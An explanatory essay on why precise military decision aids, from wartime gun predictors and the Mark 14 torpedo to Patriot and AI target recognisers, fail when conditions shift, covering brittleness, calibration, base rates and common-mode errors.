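# How precise automated decision aids fail when conditions change quickly

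## What does it mean for a decision aid to be precise but brittle?

A decision aid is a device or program that computes, classifies or recommends something for a person who decides or acts. Armed forces have used such aids for more than a century. Gun crews in both world wars used mechanical computers to work out where to aim. Air defence crews later got computers that sort radar contacts into aircraft and missiles, and analysts today use software that finds vehicles in satellite pictures and language models that help draft plans. Many of these aids are very precise in the conditions their designers planned for. Some fail badly when those conditions change, often with no outward sign, and these failures have contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft.

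Military writers usually call computerised decision aids decision support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees, branching sets of rules that people wrote by hand. Developers now more often fit a model to large sets of examples. In *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes AI-based versions as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mainly in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks.

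Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. This warning applies even more to comparisons between a mechanical aid made of gears and a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples). Any claim that the two fail in similar ways needs evidence in each case.

### From sensing to action

The observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, is a common way to describe what an aid does. A person or machine detects an object, works out what it is and whether it matters, chooses a response, and carries it out. An aid can do any of these steps. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs of decision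 support systems into descriptions, predictions and recommendations.

Suppose a program combines drone video with intercepted radio traffic, marks a building as a probable command post, estimates how many civilians an attack would harm, and adds the building to a list. An officer reads this recommendation and accepts or rejects it. These outputs are ordinary for such systems. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* gives proposed targets, estimates of collateral damage and suggested courses of action as its examples of what they produce.

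The US Army's Patriot air defence system can both advise its operators and fire without their authorisation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes its cycle in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity. The crew add outside information, such as reports from other units, and apply the rules on when they may fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is an example of supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a person monitors it and may intervene.

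Blanchard and Bruun argue that a false identification can kill at once if a weapon acts on it automatically, but in a support system it causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard only if he or she examines the output, which automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output over contrary evidence, makes less likely. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the two categories can blur in practice. In Patriot, little may separate them, since the same radar and classification software feed both modes. Hawley goes further and argues that any automated system with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automatic.

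### Precise, accurate, brittle

Precision is how closely repeated outputs agree with one another, and accuracy is how close they are to the truth. If a rifle clamped to a bench fires ten rounds that land in a group the size of a coin, thirty centimetres to the left of the bullseye, the shooting is precise but inaccurate. A second rifle that scatters its rounds all over the target, with the bullseye at their centre, is accurate on average but imprecise.

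If a rifle groups its shots tightly but away from the bullseye, moving the sights fixes it in a minute, but only if somebody checks the target. Precision can be measured just by checking whether the outputs agree, whereas measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. In war that knowledge often arrives late or never, so people can mistake consistent outputs for accurate ones.

The accuracy of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, is the share of cases it gets right in a particular set. If a program labels 95 per cent of its test pictures correctly, we can expect similar accuracy only on similar pictures.

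Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when a case falls outside the conditions an aid was built or trained for. Hawley calls the logic that decides when Patriot fires brittle because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Those cases fell to the crew, if the crew had the time and skill to judge them. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former naval aviator, gives the definition most often repeated for AI. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples come mostly from driverless cars. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver infers where the line runs, but a driverless car loses the lane because the edges in the camera image no longer match the pattern its software relies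 on.

Neither definition is limited to learned systems. A textbook glossary entry, *brittleness*, lists limited training data, narrow expertise and unstated design assumptions as causes, and it describes narrow expertise as a common problem in the hand-written expert systems of earlier decades.

An aid's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its stated performance holds. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States fielded briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and Hawley considers near-total automation a reasonable choice for that task. The same logic did not suit Patriot, which works lower down, in cluttered air where mistaken identifications are considerably more likely. Crews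 were initially told not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

Nobody can tell just from a learned system's design where its operating limits lie. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A target recogniser may work well in clear weather but badly in fog, or well in desert but badly in jungle, and a single successful field trial would reveal neither weakness.

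In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) divides brittleness into two claims, that a system works very well within certain bounds and that it fails easily outside them, and he doubts both. On the first claim, the best image classifiers of 2020 ranked the correct label first a little under 90 per cent of the time. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even the lowest aviation standard he cites, one failure per thousand hours. Such a classifier is unreliable even within its bounds, which is a different problem from brittleness.

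Lohn took a thousand ordinary photographs, degraded them in ten ways (such as blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the picture) at ten strengths, and ran five neural networks on them without retraining. Performance mostly declined gradually, though in some cases it dropped suddenly. Lohn also cites results comparing Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, with human transcribers. On clear recordings of people reading newspaper text, the program got 3.1 per cent of words wrong and the transcribers 5.0 per cent. On real recordings with background noise, the program got 21.6 per cent wrong and the transcribers 11.8 per cent.

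Lohn reads this as a gradual decline, comparable in size to the human one. The same numbers also support a less favorable reading, because the program's error rate rose about sevenfold while the human rate a little more than doubled. The program did better than people in the easy case and much worse in the hard one. Lohn also grants that some of the noisy speech may have resembled the training data, which would have made the program look better than it should. All of these systems are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the methodological point has held up better. Whether an aid's performance drops suddenly or gradually should be measured for each aid and each kind of change, not assumed because the aid is called "brittle".

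### How long a fact stays true

An aid relies on facts such as where a truck is, what a building is for, or what a missile launcher looks like from above. Each of these facts eventually stops being true. The update cycle is the time it takes to bring the aid, its data or its operators up to date after such a change. An aid stays reliable only while its update cycle is shorter than how long the relevant facts stay true.

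If a quantity changes at a rate *r* and the task can tolerate an error of *d*, a measurement of it stays usable for a time *d/r*, and the update cycle has to be shorter than that. For example, if a truck moves at 15 metres a second and a weapon can miss by 30 metres and still be effective, the truck's reported position is usable for two seconds. A sensor that refreshes every second is fast enough. If a photograph takes an hour to reach the gun, the truck may have driven 54 kilometres by then.

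Other facts change abruptly from one state to another, as when a barracks becomes a clinic. Analysts need to recheck these facts at intervals much shorter than the average time between changes, and even then some records will be out of date. If buildings of some type change use at random, once in ten years on average, and analysts recheck each record every two years, roughly one record in ten is out of date at any given moment.

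Four things can change, and they do so at very different speeds.

The target's motion changes in seconds. The sensor and the computation must be fast enough to keep up, and the weapon's time of flight must be short enough, because a shell receives no new information in flight.

The mix of objects present can change within hours, and this can make an aid's alarms unreliable even though the aid works exactly as before. Software might recognise every enemy missile but also mislabel one friendly aircraft in a hundred as a missile. On a day with a hundred missiles and a hundred friendly aircraft, one alarm in 101 is false. If the enemy then almost stops firing, and one missile arrives among a thousand friendly aircraft, ten alarms in eleven are false. This happens because the base rate has fallen, meaning that missiles are a smaller share of everything the aid observes. The important delay is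 the time commanders take to notice this and change the settings or the rules for firing.

The facts a decision aid stores about a place usually go out of date over months or years, and nothing in the aid signals when this happens. The people who maintain the database decide when to update it.

Sensor data can change within minutes when fog comes in, or at once when a new sensor replaces the old one. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson. An experimental target recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. On data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. This evidence is one officer's spoken summary, with no count of cases. The sensor, the angle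 and the number of missiles also changed together, so the test cannot show which of them reduced its accuracy.

Adapting a system to this last kind of change can be slow. Cummings notes that every new sensor, and every new set of conditions for an existing one, requires a large amount of training data that may not exist yet. A car company can collect more by sending out more cars with cameras, but an air force has few chances to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, which is one reason researchers have turned to artificially generated pictures. Browne and Bailey make the broader point that without continued oversight, a system that was ready when it was deployed can later become "un-ready".

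A short update cycle is necessary for reliability but does not guarantee it. Patriot's automatic mode was outside the range of conditions it could handle from the day the Army fielded it, so faster updates of the radar picture would not have helped.

### The kinds of error

Five errors recur across otherwise very different aids:

- A false alarm: the aid reports a target where there is none, as when radar interference led a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
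- A miss: a real target is there and the aid does not report it.
- A wrong identity: the object is real and the label is wrong, for instance a friendly aircraft with the label of an enemy missile.
- Right coordinates for the wrong object: the weapon lands exactly where its crew sent it, and what stands there is not what they believed.
- Misplaced confidence: the aid's stated certainty does not match how often it is right. In the Air Force test the program gave its answers 90 per cent confidence and got about a quarter of them right.

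Reducing either of the first two tends to increase the other, because an operator who makes an aid more sensitive to catch more real targets will generally get more false alarms. The fourth is the clearest case of precision without accuracy, and a better weapon does not prevent it. The last is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. It makes the other four more dangerous because a low confidence score is often the only prompt for a person to check.

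### Compared with what?

People fail under rapid change too. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, writes that operators trained only through rote drills become brittle in the same sense as the software. He also says that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to control each step, and that a crew that insisted on doing so in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once, could be overwhelmed. In that case, people would die because the crew distrusted the machine.

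An aid's failure rate means little unless it is compared with the alternative available at that moment. For a suspicious building, the alternative may be an analyst with another day to look. For a volley of missiles, it may be a crew with seconds to act, or no interception at all.

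## Why do aiming computers miss targets that change course?

To hit a moving target, a gunner has to aim where the target will be when the shell arrives. A heavy anti-aircraft shell of the 1940s could take more than twenty seconds to reach a bomber, which covered two kilometres or more in that time. Fire-control computers, which navies and armies also called directors, predictors or clocks, calculated where to aim very precisely, using a method that suited targets on a steady course. If the target turned, a precise calculation could send every shell to the wrong place.

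The calculation has four steps. Observers or a radar measure the target's direction and distance, and its height if it is an aircraft. The computer compares successive positions to estimate the target's velocity. It multiplies that velocity by the shell's time of flight and adds the result to the present position to predict the target's future position. Finally, it converts the predicted position into a bearing and elevation for the gun, corrected for factors such as wind and air density, and into a fuze setting if the shell has to burst after a fixed time.

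The predicted position depends on the time of flight, which in turn depends on the distance to that position. Designers either had the mechanism repeat the calculation until the two agreed or took a shortcut. The Ford Rangekeeper, a mechanical computer that the US Navy first put to sea in 1916, treated the time of flight as proportional to the range.

Extrapolation also magnifies errors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on anti-aircraft prediction for the US government during the Second World War. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) points out that a tracking error too small to spoil a shot at the target's present position can still spoil one at its future position. One simple method he tested draws a line from the target's position ten seconds ago to its position now, and extends it twenty seconds ahead. The prediction is three times the current reading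 minus twice the old one, so a five-yard error in the current reading becomes a fifteen-yard error in the prediction. Clock errors can also put the prediction in the wrong place. In 1991 a Patriot battery looked for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place because its timekeeping had drifted.

### The size of the miss

The shell can miss even when all the measurements are perfect. If a target at position *p* moves at velocity *v* and the shell needs *t* seconds to arrive, the computer predicts that the target will be at *p + vt*. But if the target starts to accelerate at a constant rate *a* just as the gun fires (turning and slowing down both count as acceleration), it will be at *p + vt + ½at²* when the shell arrives. The shell therefore misses by *½at²*.

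The miss distance does not depend on the target's speed, so in this respect a fast aircraft is no harder to hit than a slow one if it flies straight. The miss distance does grow with the square of the shell's time of flight, so a shell that takes twice as long misses by four times as much.

If an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second (360 kilometres an hour) banks into a 45-degree turn as the gun fires, it accelerates sideways at 1 g, or 9.81 metres per second squared. For a shell that takes ten seconds to arrive, the formula gives a miss of 490 metres. This is slightly too high because the formula keeps the direction of the acceleration fixed, while in a real turn it rotates with the aircraft. The aircraft actually follows a circle with a radius of *v²/a*, or about 1,020 metres, which puts it 450 metres to the side of the predicted point and 150 metres short of it. The total miss is just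 under 480 metres.

Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards (37 metres) of the aircraft as a hit. If the aircraft makes a 1 g turn, a shell misses by more than that after 2.7 seconds of flight. For a shell that takes twenty seconds to arrive, a steady acceleration of less than a fiftieth of a g is enough to cause a miss. A pilot can unknowingly produce that acceleration by banking about one degree.

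Better instruments cannot help with a turn that starts after the gun fires, and they help less than one might expect with a turn already under way. Designers average the target's velocity over some period *T* to suppress tracking errors, so the estimate is on average *T/2* seconds out of date. In a steady turn, this lag adds *½aTt* to the miss, where *a* is the target's acceleration and *t* is the shell's flight time. With ten seconds of averaging and a twenty-second flight, the miss grows by half. A shorter averaging period reduces the lag but lets in more noise. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, describes how engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) faced this trade-off when they first connected radars to gun computers.

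Precision can even reduce the chance of a hit when the target changes course. If a battery's shells all burst within a few metres of one another but 100 metres from the aircraft, they all miss. With a wider scatter, one might burst close enough to hit it.

### Ships and the changing range

Large ships turn slowly, so straight-line prediction is often good enough for them. A battleship turning at 20 knots with a radius of 500 metres would be about 40 metres from its predicted position after 20 seconds. After 40 seconds it would be about 170 metres away, roughly its own length.

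Naval designers also had to deal with ranges that change at a varying rate even when neither ship turns. If two ships on opposite courses, each at 25 knots, pass 10,000 metres apart, the range falls until they pass and then rises. At the moment of passing, the range's acceleration is the square of the ships' relative speed divided by the distance, or about 0.066 metres per second squared. If a crew sets a range clock to the correct rate at that moment and doesn't adjust it, the clock will be about 120 metres out after a minute. It would have no error if the ships were on the same course at the same speed.

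Before the First World War, the Royal Navy could choose between two machines that tracked a changing range differently. Frederic Dreyer, a naval officer, designed a table on which operators plotted ranges and bearings against time. They read the rate of change from the slope and set a clock to run at that rate until they changed it. Arthur Pollen, a civilian inventor, offered the Argo Clock, which used the courses and speeds of the two ships to recalculate the range rate continuously as their positions changed. The Dreyer Table stayed correct while the range rate was steady or its operators kept up with the changes. The Argo Clock could follow a changing rate unaided, but only if the enemy held his course and speed. When the enemy turned, both machines were wrong until their crews had measured the new course.

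The Admiralty mostly chose the Dreyer Table over the Argo Clock. Britain's battlecruisers shot poorly at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and historians still disagree about why. Jon Sumida has argued that the Admiralty rejected the better machine, and that this left its fleet less able to hit at long range when the range was changing fast. John Brooks replies that the Dreyer Table could cope with changing rates if it had a competent crew, and he blames the poor shooting on training, rangefinding, poor visibility and the way the battlecruisers were handled. Other British ships with Dreyer Tables scored a higher share of hits that day, which supports his view. The battlecruiser *Queen Mary* offers some support for Sumida's, because it had an Argo Clock and its German opponents admired its shooting, but it blew up within the first hour and a single ship is weak evidence either way.

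### Aircraft

The Royal Navy's High Angle Control System, which entered service in the early 1930s, shows how much an anti-aircraft computer could depend on its target flying steadily. Its crew measured an aircraft's height and bearing, and judged its direction of flight by lining up a mark in a pair of binoculars with the fuselage. In the early versions, they estimated its speed from the type of aircraft rather than measuring it. The computer then moved prisms inside the rangefinder at the rate these figures implied. The figures were right if the aircraft appeared to stand still in the sight, and the operator adjusted them if it drifted.

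This feedback loop converges on the right answer if the crew has enough time and the target flies straight, but neither was true when a dive bomber attacked. In 1940 the Navy began to add a gyroscopic unit that measured the target's speed and direction, and radar that measured its range. These measurements removed much of the guesswork, but crews still fired at the target's extrapolated position.

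American equipment was better but had the same limit. Mindell writes that the US Navy's radar-assisted fire control worked fairly well against targets flying high and straight, but failed against fast, manoeuvring ones at close range. In 1944 the Navy's Mark 37 system used about 1,000 five-inch shells for each aircraft it brought down. The true number was probably higher, because this figure relies on the gunners' own claims.

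One way to reduce the miss is to shorten the shell's time of flight. Major A. V. Kerrison designed a predictor for the British Army's 40-millimetre Bofors gun, which engaged low-flying aircraft at short range. Operators kept a telescope on the aircraft, and the speed at which the mechanism turned to follow it gave the aircraft's rate of movement across the sky. Another crew member supplied the range, and hydraulic motors pointed the gun. Kerrison could leave out many of the corrections that long-range predictors needed, because they hardly mattered at short range.

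If an aircraft makes a 1 g turn while a shell is in flight, it ends up about 20 metres from the predicted point after two seconds and 490 metres away after ten. A Bofors shell exploded only on contact, so a 20-metre error was still a miss, but the gun fired rapidly and sent the next shells with a corrected aim. The Kerrison Predictor gained a reputation for hitting almost anything that flew in a straight line, including dive bombers, which fly nearly straight in their final dive.

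### Wiener's statistical predictor

Wiener was working on heavy guns at long range, where he could not shorten the shell's flight time, so he tried to improve the prediction. His first designs followed a straight course very well but overshot enormously when the simulated aircraft turned from one straight leg onto another. The more closely he tuned a design to straight flight, the more unstable it became at the turns.

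Wiener then turned to statistics. A pilot who tries to fly straight still wanders about his line, but not entirely at random. If he is drifting left now, he is probably still drifting left a second later. Autocorrelation, the average product of a quantity and the same quantity a fixed time later, measures this regularity. Wiener used the autocorrelations of a recorded flight to calculate how much weight to give each position in the last ten seconds so as to minimise the average squared error of a prediction twenty seconds ahead. He made clear that this could work only if the statistics stayed much the same from flight to flight.

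The Army's Antiaircraft Board gave him recordings of two flights, courses 303 and 304. He set his weights using course 303. On that course, his predictions were closer to the aircraft than the simple ten-second line's 67 per cent of the time, but they produced only 43 hits to the line's 41. On course 304, which he had not used to set the weights, his predictions produced 48 hits and the line's produced 53.

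Part of the problem was that Wiener measured success by average squared error, because he could find no way to handle the number of hits mathematically. He knew that cutting an error from 1,000 yards to 700 greatly reduces the average squared error without bringing down any more aircraft.

In January 1943 he reported a second comparison, this time using statistics from both flights and removing the ten-second limit on past data.

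| Method | Hits, course 303 | Hits, course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| Straight line from the position ten seconds earlier | 22 | 55 |
| Straight line with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

Wiener could easily gain a few hits on either course separately, but not on both at once. Two flights are a very small sample, and he said a proper design would need data from dozens of courses, probably hundreds. He hesitated to ask for this during the war because it might tie up the country's resources and any great improvement would come too late, but he firmly recommended it for the armed services' long-term programme.

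He also considered why so much mathematics had achieved so little. Poor tracking and the ten-second limit in the first test might have contributed, but he was convinced that the main cause was that the aircraft could change its path while the shell was in the air. He concluded that when an aircraft took deliberate evasive action at 10,000 feet or more, its path was too curved for any prediction to be worth attempting.

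The government's fire-control committee ended the project that month. Mindell finds the decision odd, though he notes that a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had performed almost as well. The work had cost little more than $30,000, and Warren Weaver, who had overseen it, thought highly of the theory. Wiener's mathematics became a foundation of post-war work on estimation and control.

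In its foreword to Wiener's report, the committee raised a different problem. If guns became deadly enough against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying that way, and the straight-flight solution would lose most of its value. It would keep some value because a weaving bomber cannot aim well. Bombsights of the period, such as the American Norden, needed a steady approach before the bombs fell.

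### A target that could not turn away

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead and an autopilot that kept its heading and height steady. It flew at about 380 miles an hour, or 170 metres a second, faster than the bombers of the day. By the reasoning above, its speed should have mattered much less than its steady flight.

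Bell Laboratories had recently developed the M-9, an electrical gun director that still relied on the assumption that a target keeps a constant altitude. According to Mindell, enemy bomber crews soon learned not to fly straight and level against it, but the V-1 had no crew to change its course in response.

The guns nevertheless did badly at first. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, reports that they destroyed fewer than one in ten of the V-1s they engaged during the first month. The reasons had little to do with prediction. British intelligence had expected the bombs to fly at up to 6,000 feet, but they arrived at 2,000 to 3,000. That was too high for light guns and too low for mobile heavy guns, which their crews could not turn by hand fast enough. Planners had placed the guns inland to protect their radars from German jamming, and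 trees and buildings there often blocked the view. Rules that let fighters chase V-1s into the gun belt restricted the gunners further.

So the target was within the computers' operating limits, but the defence around them had been planned for a different attack. Correcting the plan took a month. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, decided to move almost 1,000 guns to the coast and keep the fighters out of their way. In the weeks after the move, the guns destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. *Flying Bomb Attacks*, a newspaper report of October 1944, gives the same first and last figures. It takes them from a statement by Duncan Sandys, who chaired the committee on countermeasures, so both accounts are probably based on the same official count.

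The 74 per cent figure comes from the best week and covers only the bombs that the guns had a chance to hit. By Alexander's totals, the guns accounted for 9 per cent of all the V-1s that the defences observed before the move, and 32 per cent from then until early September. Mindell's counts are somewhat different, at 10 and 34 per cent of the whole attack. In both accounts, the guns' share rose by a factor of about three and a half.

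### Radar, director and fuze

The guns received three main pieces of new equipment at about the same time as the move. The American SCR-584 radar tracked the target automatically, even in darkness or cloud, which improved the measurement of its position. The M-9 director extrapolated the target's path and controlled the power drives that moved the guns. The proximity fuze, a miniature radio device in the shell, set off the explosive when the shell came near the target.

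Before the proximity fuze, gun crews had to set each shell to burst after a calculated time. At a shell speed of 500 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the burst 50 metres along the shell's path. The proximity fuze removed this error, but a shell that passed far to one side of the target still missed.

Only the fuze has a separate estimate. Alexander cites an estimate that it was seven times as lethal against V-1s as the time fuze it replaced. By a rough calculation, if a battery had a 10 per cent chance of destroying a V-1 and each shell became seven times as effective, the battery's chance would rise to about 52 per cent, assuming it fired the same number of shells and each shell's chance was independent of the others. To reach 74 per cent, each shell would have to be nearly thirteen times as effective, so everything else would have to contribute a factor of just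 under two.

That calculation suggests that the fuze contributed most, but it is weak evidence. The sevenfold figure is an estimate, and the batteries probably did not fire the same number of shells after the move. "Everything else" also includes the radar, the director, electrically powered guns, a clear view over the sea, freedom to fire, and practice. Engineers from MIT's Radiation Laboratory went from battery to battery to align the equipment and train the crews. All of this changed over the same few weeks, so the weekly figures cannot separate the radar's contribution from the director's.

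The combination also had some success against piloted aircraft. In March 1944, guns with the SCR-584 and the M-9 shot down aircraft that had been harassing the Allied landings at Anzio, Italy. However, the V-1 figures are not a reliable guide to how the guns would perform against piloted aircraft.

### Switching between models of motion

Modern radars follow targets with tracking filters, programs that keep a running estimate of a target's position and velocity. The best known is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. At each new radar reading, the filter compares its predicted position with the measured one and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. How far it moves depends partly on how much the designer expects the target to manoeuvre. The designer faces the same compromise as Wiener, because a filter set for little manoeuvring gives a smooth track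 that lags behind in turns, while one set for a lot keeps up with turns but gives a jumpy track in straight flight.

Engineers now often run several filters at once instead of choosing one setting. In the interacting multiple model method, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published in 1988, one filter might represent straight flight and another a steady turn. After each reading, the program gives more weight to the filter that predicted it better, then combines the filters' estimates according to their weights.

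Suppose the program starts with a weight of 95 per cent on straight flight and 5 per cent on a turn, and the next reading is twenty times as likely under the turn model as under the straight one. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood and rescaling raises the turn's weight to 51 per cent, and a second such reading raises it to about 95 per cent. The full method also allows for a small chance that the target switches between straight flight and turning from one reading to the next. The program can therefore keep the smooth track that suits straight flight and still respond to a turn within a few readings.

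Modern computers can easily handle the extra computation, but other problems remain. Designers have to decide in advance which kinds of motion to include and how often targets switch between them, and a manoeuvre that resembles none of the models will still produce a poor track. Noise can look like a turn and cause a false switch. No weighting scheme removes the delay in detecting a real turn. In a 1 g turn, the target is only 5 metres off its old line after one second and 20 metres after two, so a radar with position errors of 20 metres needs a couple of seconds to distinguish the turn from noise.

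A guided missile can use these updates in flight, so the *t* in *½at²* is the time since the last correction plus the time the missile needs to respond, rather than the whole flight time. An unguided shell cannot be corrected after firing, so even a computer that has recognised the turn must predict how long it will last. If the computer assumes the turn will continue for ten seconds and the pilot levels out as the gun fires, the shell misses by the same 480 metres as in the earlier example, but on the other side.

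## Why can precise weapons and aids fail all at once?

Precise rounds that share an error miss together, like the anti-aircraft shells that burst together 100 metres from a turning aircraft. Better manufacturing groups the rounds more closely but doesn't reduce the error they share.

Suppose a gun fires 100 rounds at a target, a round succeeds if it lands within 15 metres, and the scatter is circular and normal, so misses follow the same bell curve in every direction. If the scatter has a standard deviation of *s* along each axis, the share of rounds that land within a distance *R* of the point of aim is 1 − exp(−*R*²/2*s*²). With a standard deviation of 5 metres, about 99 rounds succeed. If an error, perhaps a misread map, then shifts every round by 40 metres, a round succeeds only if it strays at least 25 metres back towards the target. That is five standard deviations, so fewer than one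 round in a million will succeed.

| Standard deviation per axis | Successes in 100, no offset | Successes in 100, 40 m offset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 99 | 0 |
| 28 m | 13 | 5 |
| 40 m | 7 | 4 |

Against a 40-metre offset, a scatter of 28 metres gets the most hits, but that is still only five, so this is a poor argument for inaccurate guns. On average, the precise 5-metre gun gets more hits than the 40-metre gun unless the offset is present about 19 days in 20. When the offset is present, the 5-metre gun hits nothing until somebody moves the sights. Moving them restores it completely, while the 40-metre gun gains only three hits in a hundred.

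### One cause, many errors

In what engineers call a common-mode failure, many components fail together because they share a cause. The cause may be a design fault, a signal, or a database that supplies the coordinates for many strikes.

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 20 a day whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 4, so there are between 10 and 30 errors on nearly every day. If they all share one cause, the standard deviation is 140, because all 1,000 decisions are wrong on two days in 100 and none are wrong on the rest.

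Most real cases lie between these two. For *n* decisions with an error chance *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in any pair of decisions, raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 15, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 44.

Evaluators can therefore learn little about the worst day from an average error rate, and may learn nothing about it from a short trial. If all the errors share one cause, a 30-day trial will more likely than not pass without a mistake. A second copy of the same aid is also a poor backup, because it fails on the same days.

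The harm depends on how long people keep using the aid after it starts to fail. As a rough rule, harm equals the rate of use times the error rate times the time until detection. Detection here means the point at which users stop relying on the aid or correct for its error, which can come long after somebody first notices the fault. An aid that people use 50 times a day and that is wrong 4 per cent of the time produces 20 errors if detection takes ten days, and 400 if it takes 200 days. A reputation for precision can increase the harm, because people use a trusted aid more and are slower to blame it.

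### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 submarine torpedo went to war in December 1941 with three serious faults, each of which hid the next.

The Mark 14 torpedo held its depth by measuring water pressure. Water flowing past a moving body changes the pressure on its surface, so the pressure on a fast torpedo's skin usually doesn't match its depth. The designers had put the sensing port near the tail, where the pressure was too low for the torpedo's depth. The depth gear therefore steered the torpedo down as if it were running too shallow.

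The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth with a recorder that also worked by pressure. According to a history from the Naval Submarine League, the recorder happened to sit at a point in the test head where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor. Their readings therefore matched, and the torpedo appeared to run at the set depth. Tests of the recorder in still water didn't reveal the error, because it appeared only when the torpedo moved. The error grew with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

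*Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, describes several chances to catch the depth error. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which showed the depth directly, but its staff discounted the nets when they disagreed with the recorder. The warhead grew from 507 pounds of explosive to 668, while the test heads stayed light. In exercises the fleet set torpedoes to pass underneath their targets, to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far underneath they passed. In 1938 a destroyer command off California recovered torpedoes with mud on their noses in water 90 feet deep, but the Bureau's investigator put more weight on signs of poor maintenance.

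After the war began, crews reported perfect attacks that produced no hits, and the Bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau had admitted to an error of four feet that spring, and in August it accepted ten. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), submarines of the Pacific Fleet had fired over 800 torpedoes by the time of the net tests, with very little result. Until the fault was fixed, crews could easily compensate by setting each torpedo ten feet shallower.

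Correcting the depth exposed the second fault, which was in the Mark 6 exploder. It was supposed to sense a ship's disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where the hull had no armour. The Navy ran only one live test before the war, in May 1926, when Newport fired at an old submarine. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the first torpedo passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the target in two. The Bureau's history mentions only a success, on the first shot.

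Newport ran most of its other tests at one magnetic latitude, where the Earth's field points steeply downward. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field, and under a ship these are sharpest where the field is steep. Nearer the magnetic equator, where the field is almost horizontal, the exploder became unreliable. Many torpedoes blew up before they reached the target. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox counts seven that would have hit if they had not exploded early.

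Submariners estimated that these premature explosions occurred in about 10 per cent of shots, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 per cent. Submariners could not settle the disagreement by watching through a periscope, because an early explosion can look just like a hit. Admiral Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature turned off in June 1943 by most accounts, though the Bureau's history gives July.

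Crews now depended on the contact exploder, which was meant to fire when the torpedo struck the hull, and they discovered a third fault. The exploder's firing pin had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo. At the Mark 14's 46 knots, the forces in a square hit were almost twice as large and bent the guides that the pin moved along. Glancing hits were gentler and more often worked, so well-aimed torpedoes were more likely to be duds. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large tanker with its first two salvoes, then fired one torpedo after another at the motionless ship, but none of these exploded. The captain took his last torpedo home for inspection, and submariners reproduced the fault by firing at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping warheads onto steel plates. By October, they had fixed the fault by using lighter parts.

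The depth error therefore lasted about eight months into the war, the magnetic fault about eighteen months and the contact fault nearly two years. Almost all the delay was in detecting the faults, because the Navy could fix each one within weeks or a few months of identifying it.

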